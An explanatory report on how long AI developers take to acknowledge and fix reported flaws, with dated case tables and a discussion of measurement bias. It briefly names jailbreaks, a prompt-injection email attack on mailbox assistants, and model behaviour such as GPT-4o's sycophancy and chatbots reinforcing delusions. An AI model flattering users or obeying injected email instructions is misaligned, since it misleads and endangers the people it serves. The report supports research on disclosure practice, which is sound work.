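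A developer can reply to a report without acknowledging the failure. Barton-Cooper got an automated email from xAI about his jailbreak, but he couldn't tell from it whether anyone had read his report. DeepSeek answered CERT/CC after 21 days, but only to deny that the jailbreaks were a vulnerability in its system's architecture.

Developers also sometimes have good reason to delay a public acknowledgment. Under coordinated disclosure, a developer may confirm a security flaw to the finder within a day but say nothing in public until it has a fix.

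When several developers' models share a flaw, the time to acknowledgment needs to be measured separately for each developer, because one company might fix the flaw before another has heard of it.

### Four days or fifty

The measured time to acknowledgment depends heavily on which events mark its start and end, as Claude Code's decline in 2026 shows. Anthropic published its explanation of the decline on April 23 and gave exact dates for all three changes involved.

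| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days to fix | Days to public explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning | March 4 | April 7 | 34 | 50 |
| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | March 26 | April 10 | 15 | 28 |
| Instruction to write less | April 16 | April 20 | 4 | 7 |

Anthropic fixed one fault in four days, but users waited 50 days for an explanation. Fixes took about 18 days on average, though a regular user could have had trouble on and off for 47 days, from the first change to the last repair. For about six days in mid-April, none of the three changes was active.

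These intervals all start when Anthropic changed the product, not when a user noticed a problem. Anthropic says users began complaining soon after it lowered the default, but doesn't date the first complaint. Users could report a fault only after the change that caused it, so the figures in the last column are upper limits on the acknowledgment lag for each change. The lag for the decline as a whole could be longer, because the analysis apparently by Stella Laurenzo found signs of trouble in late February.

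Anthropic spent more than a week of the 15 days finding the cause of the bug that discarded reasoning, so faster reporting could have saved only a few days.

For older software, measuring from when a flaw was introduced changes the result far more. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) examined security flaws in the software packages that language-model projects rely on. The median time from a flaw's introduction to its disclosure was 56.2 months. For the 28% of flaws fixed after disclosure, the fix took a median of 25 days. Another 69% had a fix before disclosure, so measuring from disclosure would give a negative time.

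### Cases with dates

The table lists cases from several communities. "None known" means that no acknowledgment or fix appears to be public.

| Flaw and who noticed it | Start | Acknowledgment | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter's cropping favoured white faces (users) | September 2020, first post | October 1, 2020 | May 2021 | Li and colleagues |
| Whisper invents text (programmers) | About October 2022, early outside test | September 2022, at release | Partial, November 2023 | Slashdot, GDELT Project, Koenecke and colleagues |
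| Whisper does this more often to people with aphasia (researchers) | February 2024, paper | None known; general reply in October 2024 | Unknown | Koenecke and colleagues, Burke and Schellmann |
| Popular jailbreaks worked on GPT-3.5 (forum members) | January 8, 2023, first large family | None known | Partial, November 6, 2023 | Shen and colleagues |
| Chatbots can reinforce delusions (psychiatrists) | August 2023, editorial | August 4, 2025 | Partial, by October 27, 2025 | PsyPost, Landymore, OpenAI |
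| Spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary (Chinese speakers) | May 14, 2024, list on GitHub | None known | None by August 26, 2025 | MIT Technology Review, Zhang and colleagues |
| GPT-4o became sycophantic (ChatGPT users) | April 24, 2025, start of rollout; first complaint unknown | By May 2, 2025 | Partial on April 27; withdrawal began on April 28 | OpenAI |
| gpt-oss-20b recommended eating poisons in Hausa (a researcher) | 2025, day unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Inuwa-Dutse |
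| Universal jailbreak of xAI's model (a researcher) | October 2025, email | None known by August 2026 | Unknown | Barton-Cooper and Gleave |
| Claude Code reasoned less by default (programmers) | March 4, 2026, change; first complaint unknown | April 23, 2026, full explanation | April 7, 2026 | Anthropic |

OpenAI warned of the general problem when it released Whisper, so the lag for that problem is zero or even negative. But the warning didn't mention people with aphasia. OpenAI commented to the Associated Press about eight months after the paper on that group appeared, and it didn't confirm that the errors affected one group more than another.

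The lag in acknowledgment of delusions depends almost entirely on the start date. It is about two years from Østergaard's first editorial, four to five months from the emails that users sent to OpenAI's leaders in March 2025, and 11 days from when a journal received his second editorial. March 2025 is probably the fairest start, because by then OpenAI had accounts from real users.

Developers made the quickest repairs when they could undo a recent change. OpenAI took its first countermeasure three days after the GPT-4o rollout began, then went back to an older version. It had no earlier version of GPT-3.5 that resisted the forum jailbreaks, and it released a model that blocked most of them 302 days after the first post in the earliest large family of jailbreaks. The spam phrases, which are also hard to remove from a trained model, were still in OpenAI's vocabulary after 469 days. How hard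 a flaw is to fix may therefore explain more of the difference in repair times than which community reported it, although ten cases are far too few to separate the two.

### How many developers respond

Some researchers have reported the same flaw to many companies and counted the responses. These counts cover only security flaws and jailbreaks, but they include companies that did not respond, which case histories tend to leave out.

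*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) described a privacy flaw in chatbots that often let someone monitoring a network work out the subject of an encrypted conversation. The flaw is unrelated to OpenAI's Whisper. The two Microsoft researchers began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI fixed or reduced the problem in August, Mistral AI in September and Microsoft in October. By the time the researchers published in November, other providers had declined to act, and several had not responded despite repeated messages.

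The paper says that 28 providers received a warning, but it tested 28 models from only 11 hosts. The four named companies are 14% of 28 providers but 36% of 11, so the response rate depends heavily on which number is right. The dates are also imprecise. A fix "in August" for a flaw reported "in June" could have taken 32 to 91 days, and some providers may have received the warning after June.

The fixes also did not remove the flaw completely, so under a stricter definition of a fix it would still count as unfixed. In a test on a model hosted by Microsoft, one countermeasure lowered the attack's score from 97.5% to 92.9%, where 100% would mean perfect identification of the subject. McDonald and Bar Or thought this probably made the attack impractical with current techniques.

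Wu, Nan and colleagues (2026) found in *Your Mailbox Is Mine* that a malicious email could take control of AI assistants that manage people's mailboxes. They reported the problem to 67 vendors, and 22 acknowledged the risk. Those 22 included all four makers of the frameworks used to build such assistants and 18 of the 63 makers of finished apps (29%). The flaws were still unfixed at publication. The researchers describe their remaining reports as under review or awaiting repair, so some of the other 45 vendors may have been working on the problem.

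Shen and colleagues reported their jailbreak findings to OpenAI, Zhipu AI, Databricks, LMSYS and FlowGPT. Only LMSYS, the research group behind the open model Vicuna, had acknowledged the findings by the time the researchers submitted their paper. The security team at FlowGPT, a website where people share prompts, was investigating, which would count as a response under a looser definition. OpenAI had not acknowledged the report, but its November 2023 model resisted most of the prompts, so counting only acknowledgments would make OpenAI look less active than counting fixes would.

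Piao and colleagues found commitments about responding to reports in 65% of company policies that mentioned AI and 31% of those that did not mention AI. Some companies set a time limit, such as 90 days, while others promised only to reply as soon as possible. The researchers did not check whether companies kept these promises.

### Why an average of the replies is too low

Leaving unanswered reports out of the average discards information. If a developer hasn't acknowledged a flaw after 90 days, there is no acknowledgment date, but the lag is at least 90 days. Statisticians call such a record censored because the observations ended before the full lag was known.

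Suppose someone reports a flaw to ten developers on the same day. Three acknowledge it after 10, 20 and 30 days, and the other seven are still silent when the study ends on day 90. The three acknowledgments took 20 days on average. If the other seven had all acknowledged it on day 90, the average for all ten would have been 69 days, so the true average must be higher.

The median is usually less affected by extreme values than the mean, but it can't be computed when most developers haven't replied. In the email study, the median would be the time taken by the 34th-fastest of the 67 vendors, but only 22 had acknowledged anything. The median is therefore longer than the study lasted, however quickly those 22 responded.

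Wu and colleagues report neither reply dates nor a median response time for the 22 vendors that acknowledged the flaw. That median would show how long it took for about a sixth of all the vendors to acknowledge it. With the reply dates, they could have reported how long it took for a third to respond, which is the most their data could show.

*Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) covers flaws in programs that connect AI models to outside tools. Fixes took 37.3 days from the first public report, and unfixed flaws had been open for 92.3 days when data collection ended. The paper classes 41 of its 53 cases as mitigated and 12 as unmitigated or unanswered. If those groups match the fixed and unfixed flaws, and both figures are averages, the average time to a fix across all 53 cases is at least about 50 days.

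Researchers often have to combine cases that they followed for different lengths of time. They usually use the Kaplan–Meier estimate. For each day on which a reply arrived, they calculate what share of the cases still awaiting a reply received one. In CERT/CC's notice about two jailbreaks, for example, the only company statement was DeepSeek's, which came on day 21. X had been warned only 17 days before publication, so it isn't counted on day 21. One of the other six companies had replied by then, which gives an estimated response rate of 17%. Averaging only the replies would give 21 days, but the waiting times for all seven companies already averaged 39 days.

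The method assumes that developers with a short record would have behaved like the others. It also can't show whether a silent developer will ever reply. Developers that have rejected a report should have their own category, since waiting longer is unlikely to produce an acknowledgment.

Censoring can also create a false trend. A list of acknowledged flaws compiled in December 2026 can't include a flaw from that year that takes 18 months to acknowledge. Recent lags will therefore look shorter than earlier ones even if developers haven't become faster.

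### Why famous cases are a poor guide

The GPT-4o and Claude Code cases have exact dates because the developers investigated after many people complained, then published what they found. It is not known whether or when a developer replied to Inuwa-Dutse's report of poisonous advice in Hausa, and most complaints in small languages probably leave no public record.

Suppose communities find 100 flaws that make the news and 900 that do not, and developers acknowledge 90 from each group within a month. Someone who studied only the flaws that made the news would conclude that developers acknowledge 90% of flaws within a month, when the true figure is 18%.

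The fame of these cases could also bias the figures toward longer lags. Journalists have little reason to cover a complaint that a developer answers within an hour, while a long silence can become a story in itself, as it did with Claude Code. The table of cases therefore can't establish a typical lag, and it is unclear whether the lags it lists are longer or shorter than usual.

The first post about a flaw can also disappear, for instance when a platform bans a forum, as Reddit did with its main jailbreak forum. A researcher then has to date the flaw from a later copy, which makes the developer's acknowledgment look faster than it was.

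### How long reporting policies took to mention AI

Piao and colleagues looked at when companies first mentioned AI flaws in their reporting policies and compared those dates with the timing of academic research and public incidents. They did not measure how long companies took to reply about individual flaws.

| Subject | Early research | Public incidents or discussion | First policy found |
|---|---|---|---|
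| AI flaws in general | 2006 | 2012 | 2018, Tripadvisor |
| Model extraction | 2016 | Not given | 2023, Google and Microsoft |
| Prompt injection | 2019, on a related technique | Late 2022 | 2020, Asana |

Policies came 12 years after the first research on the security of machine learning and six years after the first public incidents. For model extraction, the gap was seven years. The gap was much shorter for jailbreaks and prompt injection, which people discussed widely on social media after ChatGPT's release. Policies then changed quickly. About 70% of the mentions of AI in policies date from 2023 and 2024, compared with 45% of the incidents and 46% of the academic papers.

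The date of Asana's note on prompt injection may be wrong. The paper places the note in two different months of 2020, and the term came into common use only in late 2022. If Asana is excluded, policies would have followed public discussion of prompt injection rather than preceded it.

A policy can also mention a flaw without accepting reports of it. Tripadvisor's 2018 policy mentioned its AI product only to exclude it. Companies that said nothing about AI may have been finding such flaws through their own tests, as Piao and colleagues acknowledge. Their comparison shows when companies began telling outsiders whether they accepted reports of AI flaws, which matters to someone deciding whether to write one, but it can't show how long that person would have waited for an answer.

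### Comparison with ordinary software

Ordinary software has much better records. The Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports security flaws to the companies responsible, gives them 120 days to produce a fix and publishes the dates of the report and the release. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined 1,417 of its advisories and found that the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. It rose to 148 days in the latest quarter, but that figure covers only six weeks and 28 fixed flaws.

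The yearly medians are all just under the 120-day limit, which suggests that many companies work to the deadline. Most people who report a model's bad answers can't set a deadline. Times also vary by company. Google fixed problems that outsiders reported in its Chrome browser in a median of 50 days between 2020 and 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. Reports that credited an AI system with finding the problem took 16 to 26 days.

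These medians cover only fixed flaws, so they have the same bias as an average of acknowledged cases. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), which uses records from the same programme, warns of the same bias in its own measures of repair time.

Lbath and colleagues also compared how often reports led to a fix. Software owners fixed 58% to 94% of the flaws reported by programmes that selected which reports to send, but 5% to 26% of those reported in bulk. Anthropic sent 3,216 reports directly to maintainers of other software, who had fixed 165 of the flaws by November 2026. The programmes differed in the age, severity and validity of their reports, so the way they sent reports may not explain the difference in fix rates. Still, Anthropic got few results from overloaded maintainers, much as users do when they complain to AI developers.

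Several AI repairs in the table took far less than 96 days, but this doesn't show that AI developers are more responsive than software companies. OpenAI and Anthropic run their products on their own servers and could undo a recent change for everyone at once. The benchmark also counts from a private report to the right company, whereas the count for a failure found by a community may start from a post that nobody at the company has seen. The closest match is probably the privacy flaw that McDonald and Bar Or reported, whose four known fixes took one to five months.

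### The data that nobody has collected

There seems to be no study that measures acknowledgment lag systematically by community or by language. Nobody can say whether a Yoruba speaker waits longer than an English speaker with an equally serious complaint, although the way companies rank their users makes it likely. A dataset that could answer the question would need to record, for each flaw:

- the community that found it and the language of the conversation
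- the dates of the first post, the first reproduction and the first formal report, with archived copies
- the dates on which each affected developer replied, acknowledged the flaw and fixed it, and any refusal
- the date when someone last checked, so that open cases count as censored
- its severity, the press coverage it received and the kind of fix it needed

The last group of facts would help researchers tell whether a developer was slow to respond to a particular community or the flaw was hard to fix. Researchers would also have to choose the flaws before they knew how developers would respond. For instance, they could ask native speakers of several languages to run the same test, report every serious failure through the same channel, and follow each report for six months.

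Such a study would have to be fairly large. If developers acknowledged 60% of reports about English and 40% of reports about Yoruba within 90 days, researchers would need about 100 reports in each language to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing ten languages would take about 1,000 reports, which would be a lot of work for the volunteers and the developers' staff.

Developers could measure part of this delay more easily from their own records. They could publish the number of reports they receive in each language and the share they acknowledge within 30, 90 and 180 days, without describing any flaw. Those figures would only cover the time after a report arrived, so outside researchers would still have to find out how long the community had known about the flaw before reporting it.
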